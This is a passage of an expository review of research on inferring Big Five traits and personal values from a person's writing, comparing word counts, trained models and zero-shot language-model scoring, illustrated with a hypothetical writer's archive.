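Kjell and colleagues suggest that a direct question works because it resembles a rating scale. Someone who writes that she is very satisfied, and a few minutes later agrees with the statement "I am satisfied with my life", has given the same answer twice. Everyone is writing about the same topic too, so differences in wording mostly reflect differences between people. Mood also affects both the text and the scale, which wouldn't happen with an email written years earlier. The correlation of .85 is good evidence that software can decode a self-description, but it is little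 help in judging whether software can infer the same things from writing about other subjects.

A question about something else helps much less. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used interviews in which 555 adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. Three language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, estimated the speakers' Big Five traits, and the highest correlation with questionnaire scores was .25, for conscientiousness. The questionnaire had only two items per trait, which may have lowered the correlations. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* is more encouraging. It used material such as spontaneous streams of thought, and one of the researchers told the University of Michigan that the strength of the associations had surprised the team.

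Even a private archive contains some answers to direct questions, such as a job application, a form for a therapist, or a reply to a sister who asked whether the writer was really happy. These passages are worth finding and labelling because the results on prompted text may apply to them, but probably not to the rest of the archive.

### How much text is enough

Haber tested how closely a profile based on part of someone's writing matched the profile based on all of it. With 4,000 to 5,000 words, the average difference was under ten percentile points, but it took far more words to be confident of a match that close for any one person. Profiles based on randomly chosen messages came closer to the full profile than those based on consecutive messages, so 5,000 words spread over thirty years should describe Ruth better than the same number from a single month.

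Analysing more text from each person can improve the results, but it does not always do so. Van Mil and colleagues compared the results of three older tools with developers' own questionnaire answers and found that 600 to 1,200 words per person worked best, but the average error rate was 41%. When Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o Mini only 100 tokens of each interview, roughly 75 words, most correlations were below .06. At 1,000 tokens the best correlation reached .22, and the full transcript did no better. *Predicting Human Trustfulness from Facebook Language* (Zamani, Buffone and Schwartz, 2018) reports that errors shrank as people's word counts rose, while Di Cursi and colleagues saw no steady improvement in their six longest texts.

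A few thousand words therefore seem to be enough to make a crude score stable, but none of these studies tested a current model on a million words by one person. More text reduces only random error, so another 90,000 words of client email would make Ruth's conformity score more precise, but it would still be misleading.

It would help if a model could detect when it had too little text to assess a person. Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, tested this with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They gave it tweets by 294 people, usually 100 per person, and asked for trait scores and a confidence rating from 0 to 1. As they removed tweets, the correlations between the model's scores and people's self-reports fell towards zero for every trait, but its stated confidence stayed fairly high. Even with all the tweets, its confidence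 in its openness scores averaged .79, though those scores correlated at −.03 with self-reports. On a separate set of student essays, where the correlations were between .24 and .29, the model was more confident when it gave higher scores, but those scores were no more accurate.

Newer models may be better at this, but one can check without relying on the model's self-assessment by splitting each part of the archive at random into two halves and profiling them separately. If the two profiles of Ruth disagree, there is too little text. If they agree, the profile is at least stable, though, as with Jenny's letters, agreement doesn't show that it is true.

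### Writing with help from AI

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, software has helped write a growing share of what people send. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimated that by late 2024 language models had helped with about 18% of the text in consumers' complaints about financial companies. Ruth's recent email may well contain paragraphs that she approved but didn't write.

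In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) measured how polishing by language models affects the inference of traits from writing. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini polish texts by people who had completed questionnaires, then applied classifiers trained on the original texts. For personality, the classifiers' score on a standard measure of accuracy fell from .66 to .60, where guessing would have scored .51. Polishing removed about two fifths of their advantage over guessing. A classifier trained on polished text might recover some of that advantage.

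The polishing also made authors look older, more open, more agreeable and less extraverted than they were. If Ruth began using an assistant in 2023, a program could report that her personality changed that year. Sourati and colleagues add that rewriting erased many known links between words and traits, but some of the links they count as erased barely changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns, for example, fell from .064 to .055 and lost statistical significance.

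Malik and Awan found that rewriting had a much larger effect on whether a program can identify an author. After a small language model rewrote blog posts for clarity and professionalism, LUAR's accuracy at picking the author out of fifty fell from 82% to 15%. On Enron emails it fell from 71% to 19%. Rewriting with GPT-4o Mini and Gemini had similar effects, and telling the assistant to preserve the author's voice helped little. In a test with twenty bloggers, eight original messages were enough to identify everybody, but accuracy on rewritten messages levelled off at around 50% as more were added. Identifying an author is a different task from inferring a trait, and Sourati and colleagues' results suggest that traits survive rewriting better than style does. Both experiments also rewrote whole texts, which may overstate the effect of ordinary use. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026),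 a similar experiment on research abstracts, treats its result as an upper bound because people use these tools selectively.

An assistant can also change what a text claims. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had a hundred people write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave some of them access to GPT-4o Mini. Neutral essays were 69% more common among heavy users than among those who wrote without it. Participants chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with. A second experiment avoids this problem by having three models edit 86 student essays from 2021. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. Claude Haiku was asked to correct only the grammar of a sentence that said the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, but its version said the drawbacks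 did not outweigh the benefits.

Sourati and colleagues report that polishing preserved meaning, but they judged this mainly by a numerical similarity score. Such a score can stay high when a sentence keeps its topic but reverses its point, and someone inferring values needs the point to be preserved.

AI-assisted text is difficult to filter out because, according to *Voice Under Revision* (2026), detectors do worse on human writing that AI has revised. Using only what Ruth wrote before November 2022 would avoid the problem, but the profile would be years out of date. For later years, her notebooks and hurried messages are more likely to be her own work than her polished emails. Her instructions to the assistant are also useful, if they survive. If she typed "say no, but don't let me sound ungrateful" and the assistant produced four gracious paragraphs, the instruction is better evidence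 of what she wanted.

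## Estimating personality traits from text

There are four common ways to turn the selected samples of Ruth's writing into trait scores: count her words, train a model on other people's writing and questionnaire answers, ask a language model for a score, or have a language model fill in a questionnaire as if it were Ruth. Her diary entry about the accounts is short enough that we can try all four on it by hand: "Did the accounts again before bed. They balance. Still couldn't sleep."

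### Four ways to score one diary entry

The 2007 version of LIWC, the word-counting program Haber used, had a dictionary of 64 categories, according to *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*. The program calculates the share of a person's words that falls into each category. Ruth's entry has eleven words, so if "accounts" counts as a money word, money makes up 9% of the entry. None of the words names a negative emotion, so she scores zero on that category, which tends to go with neuroticism, although most people would guess that she was worried. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the method doesn't account for "couldn't" negating "sleep".

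A trained model has no fixed categories and learns from examples which words matter. Park, Schwartz and colleagues (2014), in *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language*, started with users of MyPersonality, the Facebook app that also supplied Di Cursi and colleagues' data. Their program counted every word and emoticon in the users' posts. It also counted two- and three-word phrases that appeared far more often than chance would predict, using this measure:

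log [ *p*(phrase) / product of the *p*(word) for each word in it ]

If "couldn't" makes up one word in a thousand and "sleep" one in two thousand, they would appear side by side by chance about once in two million words. If people actually write "couldn't sleep" once in twenty thousand words, a hundred times as often, the program treats the phrase as a unit. The program also grouped related words into topics and condensed the hundreds of thousands of counts into a smaller set. It then fitted a regression, an equation that weights each count so that the total comes as close as possible to people's questionnaire scores. If users who wrote "couldn't sleep" tended to score high on neuroticism, the phrase raises Ruth's score, even though no one programmed in a link between insomnia and worry.

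Newer trained models start from a language model instead of word counts. Researchers fine-tune the language model on texts paired with questionnaire scores, adjusting its weights until its output is close to the scores.

Asking a language model for a score without giving it training examples is called zero-shot scoring. Piastra and Catellani told ChatGPT to act as a social psychologist and score each trait from −0.5 if it did not apply to +0.5 if it did. For Ruth's entry, it might return +0.3 for both neuroticism and conscientiousness. This method takes a minute to set up, but it is unclear what 0.3 means or how it compares with a questionnaire score.

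The fourth method avoids that problem by using the questionnaire's own items. The BFI-10, a ten-item version of the Big Five Inventory, has two items per trait, which people rate from 1 to 5. Suppose the model, answering for Ruth, gives 4 to "gets nervous easily" and 2 to "is relaxed, handles stress well". The second item describes low neuroticism, so the researcher subtracts its rating from 6 and averages the two results, giving Ruth a neuroticism score of 4. Scored the same way, a 5 for "does a thorough job" and a 1 for "tends to be lazy" give her a conscientiousness score of 5. But the model also has to rate "has few artistic interests", and the entry contains no evidence about that. Its rating can only reflect general assumptions about people, as it would in a no-text baseline.

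Having a language model score questionnaire items before traits seems to work better than having it score traits directly. Zhu and Coifman (2025) found that GPT-4o's trait scores were closer to people's self-reports when it first scored each of the questionnaire's ten items.

### Blogs, Facebook posts and life stories

The texts closest in length to a lifetime's archive come from a 2010 study by the psychologist Tal Yarkoni, who collected nearly 700 blogs averaging about 115,000 words over two years. Yarkoni compared the bloggers' words with their questionnaire scores. As the British Psychological Society reported, neurotic bloggers used more negative-emotion words and conscientious ones used more words about achievement. Surprisingly, openness was linked to prepositions, longer words and formal language, but not to words about intellectual or sensory experience. University of Colorado Boulder's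 *Bloggers’ word choice bares their personalities* lists the words most closely tied to each trait, including "awful", "lazy" and "depressing" for neuroticism and "folk", "poet" and "of" for openness. Someone compiling a dictionary of openness words by hand would probably leave out "of", which is a good argument for letting a program find the words.

Two studies of Facebook users support that argument. In the first, according to Park and colleagues, predictions for 75,000 users correlated with self-reports at .21 to .29 when based on dictionary categories, and at .31 to .41 when based on all words, phrases and topics. In the second, Park and colleagues trained their own model on 66,732 users and tested it on another 4,824. The users were 23 years old on average and had written about 4,100 words each. The model's predictions had an average correlation with self-reports of .37, according to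 Peters and Matz (2023) in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*.

Trained models have done about as well on very different texts. *Explainable Personality Prediction Using Answers to Open-Ended Interview Questions* predicted the six HEXACO traits from job applicants' answers, and the average correlation was again .37. The wording of an answer was more informative about the applicant's personality than its length. *Language-Based AI Modeling of Personality Traits and Pathology from Life Narrative Interviews* reports correlations above .40 for RoBERTa, a BERT-era language model, fine-tuned on people's spoken life stories.

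Life stories are the closest of these texts to an archive in content, but they are too long for RoBERTa, which can read only 512 tokens (word pieces) at a time. *Language-based personality assessment from life narratives* (Hussain, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 1,408 people aged 55 to 64, averaging 2,513 words. The researchers split each interview into overlapping windows, then either took the median of the windows' scores or had a second network read the windows in order and learn how much weight to give each. The same procedure could process a million words of Ruth's writing, but it would use weights learned from people telling their whole life story in one sitting, and people write email differently. Current language models accept far longer texts, though Hussain and colleagues warn that long-input models tend to make poor use of the middle of a text.

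### Language models without training

Peters and Matz gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the latest 200 posts, roughly 3,400 words, from each of 1,000 users of the same Facebook app. The models scored the traits directly, twenty posts at a time, and the researchers averaged the results. The average correlation with a 100-item self-report was .27 for GPT-3.5 and .31 for GPT-4, or .29 overall. Park and colleagues had done slightly better, but they had needed questionnaires from 66,732 people. The models reached most of their accuracy with far fewer than 200 posts, although the correlations kept rising slowly for every trait except conscientiousness.

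Later models did better, on text closer to Ruth's notebooks. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Aidan Wright and colleagues used seven commercial models to score two groups of people, one that had spoken their stream of thought aloud and one that had kept daily video diaries. The models filled in a personality questionnaire as each person would, and averaging their scores gave the best agreement with self-report. Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026), in *Stories of Your Life as Others*, put the correlation for the streams of thought at .415.

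In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), who include some of the same researchers, reused the diaries to look for psychological problems. The 108 participants had described the most significant event of each day for about a minute, producing around fifteen entries and 1,800 words per person. The average scores of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, correlated at .42 with people's own daily ratings of their problems, and at .61 for negative affectivity, which is closely related to neuroticism. These correlations are somewhat inflated, because the ratings covered the same days as the diaries and the statistical method removed day-to-day noise that would still affect a real user's score.

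Zhu and colleagues had got only weak correlations from the Kent State University interviews, but fine-tuning a model on them later produced much stronger ones. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) used the 518 interviews, averaging almost 3,000 words, that had usable questionnaires. When they asked GPT-5 mini, a small model from August 2025, for scores directly, the correlation with participants' self-ratings was .16 for conscientiousness and −.09 for extraversion, so the people it rated as outgoing rated themselves, if anything, as slightly less so. They then fine-tuned the older GPT-4.1 mini on four fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest. In the better of two runs, the correlation was .72 for conscientiousness and .63 for agreeableness.

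There is reason to doubt that jump. The participants came from five earlier studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people who had been through injury or trauma, first-year students and community adults, and the interview questions varied between them. If the groups differed in average conscientiousness, a trained model could do well by recognising who was a firefighter, without detecting how firefighters differ from one another. The questionnaire scores are also odd. Average conscientiousness and agreeableness fell below the midpoint of the scale, whereas in Hussain and colleagues' sample both were about two thirds of the way up. In a related test, a simpler trained model predicted conscientiousness better after learning from 82 people than from 414, which might happen if the useful cue were as easy to learn as group membership. None of this proves that the models relied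 on group membership. Correlations within each group would settle the question, but the published ones pool all five groups.

Another comparison suggests that training helps, but by a smaller margin. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026) compared several methods of scoring written answers to open-ended questions. Zero-shot scoring did worst and fine-tuning best, though every method showed some validity. Wigler and colleagues report that the sample was 904 people and that the fine-tuned model's scores correlated .53 with self-reports.

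This advantage is hard to use with an archive. Fine-tuning requires many people to provide both the same kind of writing and questionnaire answers, and hardly anyone has done that with thirty years of notebooks. Whoever profiles Ruth will probably have to rely on zero-shot scoring or on a model trained on a different kind of writing.

Wigler and colleagues' own experiment used models from 2026, but on AI-written text. Claude Opus 4.6 turned the questionnaire scores of 290 real people into descriptions of them, GPT-4.1 used the descriptions to write life-story interviews in character, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then filled in the questionnaire from the interviews alone. The recovered scores correlated at .75 with the originals, not far below the correlation of roughly .89 between people's own scores when they take such a questionnaire twice. Wigler and colleagues say this result can't be compared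 with results on human writing. GPT-4.1 was writing to express a personality profile, and it may associate the same ways of talking with conscientiousness as Claude does. Still, the experiment makes it less likely that current models can't recognise traits in prose. Correlations may be lower for real people because they leave a lot out of their writing, or because their questionnaire answers are a poor guide to what they put in.

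### Why the results disagree

How well traits can be estimated from text depends partly on what people are writing about. Chawota and colleagues found that questions designed to draw out a particular trait worked better than generic ones because the answers contained more relevant material. Diaries and streams of thought let people talk about whatever matters to them, while the Kent State interviewers asked about stressful experiences, and anyone describing a frightening fire might sound neurotic.

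Preparing the text can also remove evidence of personality. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, removed punctuation and "stopwords", common words that carry little information about the topic. The standard English list includes "I", "no" and "not", so "I did not sleep" would have become "sleep". This can't be the main reason for the weak scores, because Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues later gave GPT-5 mini the original conversations and it did no better. Anyone preparing an archive should still keep the stopwords.

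The criterion matters at least as much. When Chawota and colleagues trained models to predict how human judges rated the answers, the correlations averaged .83, compared with .53 for self-reports. Models can evidently learn to predict the impressions a text gives human readers. The gap comes from what the writers knew about themselves but didn't write down, and from what they got wrong about themselves.

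Short questionnaires add noise. In the Kent State sample, the two openness items had a reliability of only .43, so by the formula given earlier, even a perfect reader's estimates could not have correlated with the scores above about .66. Correcting for reliability also gives another reason to doubt the fine-tuned result for conscientiousness. With a questionnaire reliability of .69, the correlation of .72 becomes .86, which would mean that 3,000 words about a bad experience reveal almost everything about how conscientious someone is.

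Correlations also shrink when the people in a sample are alike. If a method reaches *r* in one group, and a second group has only a fraction *u* of the first group's spread on the trait, the method should reach

*ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²)

provided its errors stay the same size. A correlation of .40 falls to .21 when the spread halves. Openness scores in the Kent State sample had about half the spread of conscientiousness scores (.63 against 1.30), so a program that was equally sensitive to both traits would still have looked much worse on openness.

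Measures of error can reverse the ranking. GPT-5 mini's typical error was smallest for openness, at under .7 of a point, and more than twice as large for conscientiousness, the trait on which its correlation was highest. As with Di Cursi and colleagues' Facebook users, a guess near the average was rarely far off. Zhu, Li and colleagues also sorted scores into low, moderate and high and counted how often a model was at most one category off. One model got 100% on three traits, but so would a program that always answered "moderate".

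As with the readings of Jenny's letters, models can agree with each other and still be wrong. When three models in that study were asked directly for trait scores, they agreed with each other at .54 to .76, far better than any of them agreed with the participants. Averaging several models, as Wright and colleagues did, removes the errors particular to each model but leaves any they share.

### Which traits, and whose

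| Source | Text and method | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Matz | Facebook posts, GPT-4 asked directly | .33 | .26 | .32 | .32 | .29 |
| *Explainable Personality Prediction Using Answers to Open-Ended Interview Questions* | Job applicants' answers, trained model | .45 | .40 | .44 | .28 | .30 |
| Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues | Interviews, GPT-5 mini asked directly | −.03 | .16 | −.09 | .07 | −.03 |
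| Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues | Interviews, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, better run | −.14 | .72 | .17 | .63 | .40 |

The job applicants took a HEXACO questionnaire, so their "neuroticism" is really emotionality, and HEXACO also defines agreeableness a little differently.

Openness is the easiest trait to estimate in the first two rows and the hardest in the last. The first two deserve more weight because the last result comes from two unreliable items and a narrow range of scores. Extraversion is also relatively easy to estimate in the first two rows. On Facebook, though, the differences between traits were too small to be statistically reliable.

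How accurately neuroticism can be estimated may depend most on how private the writing is. Accuracy was middling on Facebook, where people post for everyone they know. Negative affectivity, a closely related trait, was the domain estimated most accurately from the diaries Ringwald and colleagues studied. Vazire's argument about traits that are hard to see from outside would predict this pattern. If the pattern also holds for written notebooks, Ruth's notebooks would be a better source on her worrying than her email.

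Few studies check whether a program estimates some people's traits better than others', but Peters and Matz compared results for men and women. On the questionnaires, women scored higher than men on agreeableness and neuroticism. Both GPT models rated women higher on every trait except neuroticism, and they exaggerated the gap in agreeableness. Their scores for men were also further from the questionnaire scores than their scores for women on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. Yet the models ranked men relative to other men about as well as they ranked women relative to other women. The error was in the level of the scores, which a user is unlikely to notice. An agent that overrates Ruth's agreeableness because she is a woman might accept a late payment on her behalf when she would have sent a second invoice.

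The evidence on age is thinner. GPT-3.5 made larger errors for older users on openness and conscientiousness and smaller ones on agreeableness, while GPT-4 showed no difference. But "older" meant the older half of a group whose average age was 24. Ringwald and colleagues' diarists were all between 18 and 40. Ruth, at fifty-two, is closest in age to the people in the life-story interviews, and those studies used trained models. The University of Michigan acknowledged that Wright and colleagues had not examined whether accuracy varied by age, gender or race.

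### Compared with friends and family

In that study, Wright and colleagues found that the models' agreement with self-report matched or exceeded published benchmarks, including the usual agreement between people and those who know them. The university's announcement went further, suggesting that AI may understand people "maybe even better than your close family and friends". The university also noted that the study had not tested the models against anyone's actual friends or relatives.

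Peters and Matz did have such ratings, though for only 68 users. Facebook friends rated these users on a ten-item questionnaire, and their ratings correlated with self-reports at .30 on average, about the same as GPT-4's scores did in the full sample. This is a low standard, since the informants in Dobewall and colleagues' study reached .51, higher than any zero-shot average in this section. A language model given a few thousand words therefore seems to estimate personality as well as a Facebook friend filling in a short questionnaire, but probably not as well as a close relative such as a sister.

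Scores from language and ratings from friends also go wrong in different ways, so they are worth combining. Park and colleagues found that scores from Facebook language added information that friends' ratings lacked. For conscientiousness, though, Peters and Matz found that the GPT models' ratings and the friends' ratings agreed with each other more than either agreed with the users' self-ratings. Perhaps outsiders notice carelessness that people don't admit to. Or perhaps misleading posts skewed both sets of ratings in the same way, in which case Ruth's sister would be a useful check on the program only if she relied on what Ruth does rather than on what Ruth writes to her.

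## Estimating values from text

Values are harder to infer from writing than neuroticism is. A worried person tends to sound worried whatever the topic, so almost any page of Ruth's writing holds some evidence of neuroticism. Values show most clearly when someone gives up one good thing for another, as Ruth did when she turned down the staff job, and most pages record no such choice.

People also leave out what they take for granted. Ruth has never written that she wants to live in a country at peace, because everyone she knows wants that too. Someone who has gone to the same church for fifty years may mention it only when a service conflicts with lunch plans, while a recent convert may write about faith every night. A questionnaire avoids this problem by asking everyone about the same values, including those they would have no reason to write about.

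Even when a value word appears, the writer may not be endorsing the value. In Ruth's email, "security" mostly refers to passwords, and her one mention of a family tradition is about the annual argument over the turkey. If she wrote that her father worshipped success, she could be explaining her own ambition or her lack of it.

Other people can recognize a person's values to some extent. In Dobewall and colleagues' study, informants agreed with self-ratings almost as well on values as on the Big Five. But informants have watched the person make choices, while a program has access only to the choices that appear in the person's writing.

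### Subtracting the average rating

Questionnaires have a problem too, because some people tick high numbers for everything. Since values are priorities, researchers usually centre the scores by subtracting each person's average rating across the whole questionnaire:

centred score = average rating for one value − average rating for all items

Suppose Ruth and her sister fill in a shortened questionnaire that covers four values, with the same number of items for each, and rate every item from 1 to 6.

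| Value | Ruth's rating | Ruth, centred | Sister's rating | Sister, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 6.0 | +0.8 | 3.6 | −0.3 |
| Benevolence | 5.6 | +0.4 | 4.6 | +0.7 |
| Security | 5.4 | +0.2 | 4.8 | +0.9 |
| Power | 3.8 | −1.4 | 2.6 | −1.3 |
| **Average** | **5.2** | **0** | **3.9** | **0** |

Ruth rated security higher than her sister did, but it ranks third among Ruth's values and first among her sister's. When each woman's ratings are centred on her own average, Ruth's sister has the higher score for security. The centred score is the one that matters when security conflicts with another value.

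Centring has two drawbacks. It makes the four scores add up to zero, so a program that wrongly raises Ruth's score for power must lower her others. It also makes someone who cares passionately about all four values look the same as someone who is lukewarm about all four.

### Counting value words

The simplest way to estimate values from text is to count words, on the assumption that people write more about what matters to them. Boyd, Wilson and colleagues, in *Values in Words* (2015), drew their categories from the writing itself. They asked 767 people online to complete the Schwartz Value Survey and to write for at least six minutes about the values that guided their lives, and for another six about what they had done in the past week. They then used software to group words that tended to occur in the same essays, and found sixteen themes in the essays on values, such as religion, work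 and honesty.

Some themes matched the survey in expected ways. For example, people who used more religious words scored higher on tradition. But the links were weak, with correlations mostly between .1 and .2. Boyd and colleagues took this as evidence against the survey, because their themes were related to fourteen of the twenty-seven kinds of everyday activity in the other essays, and the survey's values to only six. But they did not observe what participants actually did, and comparing one essay with another favours the themes. The same person wrote both essays in one sitting, and someone with children on her mind is likely to mention them in both.

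A short text can score high on a theme because of only a few words. The program gave one participant's 84-word essay a score of 4.76% for work, more than four times the average, based on four words. Judging by the theme's most typical words, these were "work", "hard" and two uses of "best", one of them in a sentence about hoping for the best.

In *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary* (2020), Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues started from Schwartz's ten values instead. At least two experts assigned each of more than 20,000 candidate words to one of the ten values or rejected it. The researchers kept words that tended to occur alongside others for the same value in at least two of four large collections of text, which left 1,068. "Safe" and "dangerous" both count towards security, because someone preoccupied with security should use both. A writer's score for each value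 is how often they use its words, minus how often they use value words in general.

Two groups, Facebook users and the people who wrote essays for Boyd and colleagues, had supplied both text and answers to the Schwartz Value Survey. On Facebook, word counts correlated significantly with survey scores for the same value for six of the ten values, with correlations from .10 to .16. In the essays, seven correlations were significant, ranging from .12 to .31. The correlations for power, security and conformity were close to zero in both groups.

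Those three failed in an odd way. Facebook users who used more conformity words tended to rate self-direction higher (.17) and conformity, if anything, slightly lower (−.05). Use of security words also correlated with self-direction (.14) and hardly at all with security (.02). Ponizovskiy and colleagues speculate that writing about power or danger in public takes some independence, while warm words about others may be a way of fitting in. Whatever the reason, counting Ruth's many references to safety would give no grounds for concluding that she values it. Programming the method to handle words such as "not" and "very" didn't solve the problem. In the essays, the average correlation fell from .16 to .14.

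Fischer and colleagues used this dictionary to count value words in students' autobiographical stories. They also had another 150 students make up stories about four ambiguous pictures, including a boxer and a couple by a river. Psychologists have long used such pictures hoping that people will project their own motives onto them. All the correlations in this table are across people.

| Text | Words per person | Average correlation for the same value |
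|---|---|---|
| Essays on values and the past week (Ponizovskiy and colleagues) | 206 | .16 |
| Facebook posts (Ponizovskiy and colleagues) | about 3,400 | .07 |
| Two episodes from the writer's life (Fischer and colleagues) | 490 | .07 |
| Seven central memories (Fischer and colleagues) | 2,000 | .12 |
| Stories about pictures (Fischer and colleagues) | 304 | .01 |

The shortest texts gave the best estimates, because half of each one answered a direct question about values. The Facebook users had written sixteen times as much, but estimates from their writing were less than half as good.

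Length must matter to some extent, since a short text contains few value-related words to count. The students who described two episodes averaged one security word and half a tradition word each. Even the 2,000-word accounts contained only about four security words. At that rate, a million-word archive would contain around two thousand, but counting more of them wouldn't help if they indicated the wrong value, as they did on Facebook.

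Fischer and colleagues calculated their three averages from raw scores. When they centred both the word counts and the questionnaires, the averages dropped to .02, .09 and .00. They prefer the raw scores because these involve fewer assumptions. But the lower figures may be fairer, because a diligent student might both write a longer story, with more value words of every kind, and tick higher numbers throughout the questionnaire. That would produce a small correlation for every value without revealing anyone's priorities.

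This doesn't show that traits leave far more evidence in text than values do, because the trait studies with correlations near .4 used models trained on tens of thousands of people's questionnaires, and single word categories predict traits badly too. Ponizovskiy and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Chen and colleagues that combined LIWC's general word categories to predict the values of 799 Reddit users. The categories accounted for 14% to 18% of the differences between users, equivalent to correlations of about .37 to .43. But if the researchers fitted and tested the equation on the same users, 64 categories unrelated to values would account for about 8% by chance. A values model trained on as many people as Park and colleagues' trait model might do much better than the dictionary.

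### Scoring statements instead of words

A language model can distinguish text that expresses a person's values from text that doesn't, such as a password reminder. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses this ability in a method called Generative Psychometrics for Values. The method splits a long text into segments and has GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each one as a list of "perceptions", short statements that each make sense alone and reveal something the writer cares about. For example, it extracts a statement about acting generously from a schoolchild's account of handing found money to a police officer.

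A second model, ValueLlama, then scores each statement. Ye and colleagues made it by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, on statements that already had value labels. For every value, ValueLlama estimates the probability that the statement is relevant to it, and the probabilities that the statement supports it, opposes it or does neither. If the statement is probably relevant and the likeliest verdict is "supports" or "opposes", the score is

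probability of "supports" − probability of "opposes"

Otherwise the statement gets no score for that value. Ruth's entry about the staff job might become "Prefers lower pay to having to ask an employer for time off", with these invented probabilities:

| Value | Relevant | Supports | Opposes | Neither | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | .97 | .94 | .02 | .04 | +.92 |
| Power | .70 | .10 | .75 | .15 | −.65 |
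| Security | .60 | .15 | .30 | .55 | none |
| Tradition | .03 | – | – | – | none |

Ruth's overall score for self-direction is the average over all the statements that received one.

This method fixes two of the dictionary's faults. A sentence can now count against a value, and a value that Ruth never mentions gets no score instead of a low one. But averaging ignores how often she mentions a value. One firm remark about independence in thirty years would give her the same score as a thousand would, so a profile made this way should report how many statements each score is based on. It will also be hard to compare people on values that almost nobody speaks against. If nearly every statement about loved ones supports benevolence, nearly everyone will score close to +1.

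On 200 test statements, ValueLlama was right about whether a statement was relevant to a value 90% of the time and about whether it supported or opposed that value 91.5% of the time. Since 146 of the statements supported the value, a program that always answered "supports" would have scored 73% on the second task. The statements came from a benchmark built from psychological questionnaires, which are worded more plainly than diaries.

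Ye and colleagues then applied the whole method to 791 personal blogs from 2004. They call the results stable because 86.6% of the individual scores agreed with the same blogger's overall score for that value. But the overall score is an average of those individual scores, so most of them were bound to agree with it. Comparing each blogger's statements with another blogger's profile would have shown how much of the agreement was specific to that blogger. A map of how the values related to each other across bloggers looked roughly like Schwartz's circle, though conservation was too far from the other values.

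The comparison with the Personal Values Dictionary was much less encouraging. For Schwartz's four broad groups of values, the two methods' scores for the same blogs correlated at .04, .07, .04 and .09. Ye and colleagues count these correlations in their method's favour because they are positive, as the theory predicts, and give examples where the dictionary misreads a sentence and their method doesn't. But correlations this small mean the two tools rank bloggers almost independently, so at least one must be measuring values badly. It is impossible to tell which from these blogs, because they come with the bloggers' age and gender but no values questionnaire. The dictionary's scores have at least some link to what people say they value. The newer method is better at interpreting a sentence, but nobody has tested on these blogs whether that makes it better at describing a person.

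Stronger models would probably extract and label the statements more accurately than GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama model. Researchers would still need a sample of people who supplied both an archive and an independent account of their values.

### When readers disagree

Readers can understand a sentence and still disagree about which value to label it with. Ye and colleagues contrast their method with the dictionary using a sentence about someone whose goal since childhood has been to become a pilot. The dictionary assigns it to self-direction because it contains the word "goal". One reader might prefer achievement, another stimulation, and someone who knew that the writer's mother was a pilot might choose tradition.

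Specialists disagree about the categories. Ponizovskiy and colleagues had to drop words when their experts couldn't agree on a value for them. They also report that researchers who grouped value words without a theory found different numbers of categories: six in a study of Estonian, five in a comparison of Spanish, Austrian and Dutch, and a hundred in a project that used paid online workers.

On the 200 test statements, GPT-4 Turbo also disagreed with the benchmark's labels about one time in eight when judging whether a statement supported or opposed a value, and one time in five when judging whether the value was relevant at all. This may be because relevance is the vaguer question. For example, Ruth's remark about the dentist certainly doesn't oppose security, but readers could disagree about whether it concerns security.

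A program trained on such labels learns which values readers tend to see in a text. These judgments can be much easier to predict than writers' self-reports, as Chawota and colleagues found with traits. If three readers attribute Ruth's decision to self-direction and two to hedonism, it is better to record the split than to report only self-direction. An agent can also use the split to choose a quick question for her, such as "Was it the permission you minded, or the lost free time?"

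### A month of chat with twenty people

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) did ask the writers. They recruited twenty people in their twenties through personal and professional contacts and had them chat with "Day", a chatbot based on Claude Sonnet 4. Day's instructions were to behave like a curious friend and didn't mention values. On average, participants sent 159 messages in eight or nine sessions over 24 days. They talked about dinner, exams, video games and their families.

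Each participant also answered the 57 items of the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, three for each of nineteen values, on a scale from 1 to 6. A language model answered the same items on the participant's behalf, using only the chats, and gave a reason for every answer. In a long interview, participants then compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one from their own answers and one from the model's.

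Fifteen of the twenty participants (75%) thought their own survey chart represented them better than the model's. But the survey was an imperfect criterion too. Of the five who chose the model's chart, one said she had misread some of the survey questions, and another said that Koreans tend to pick the middle of the scale and that she might answer more decisively next time.

The model matched the participant's answer exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. If answers were evenly spread, random guessing would come within one point about 44% of the time, and always answering 4 would do so 50% of the time. But most people rate most values as fairly important, so guesses that took this into account could do better still.

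For each value, Yun and colleagues also calculated a weighted kappa, which makes a stricter comparison:

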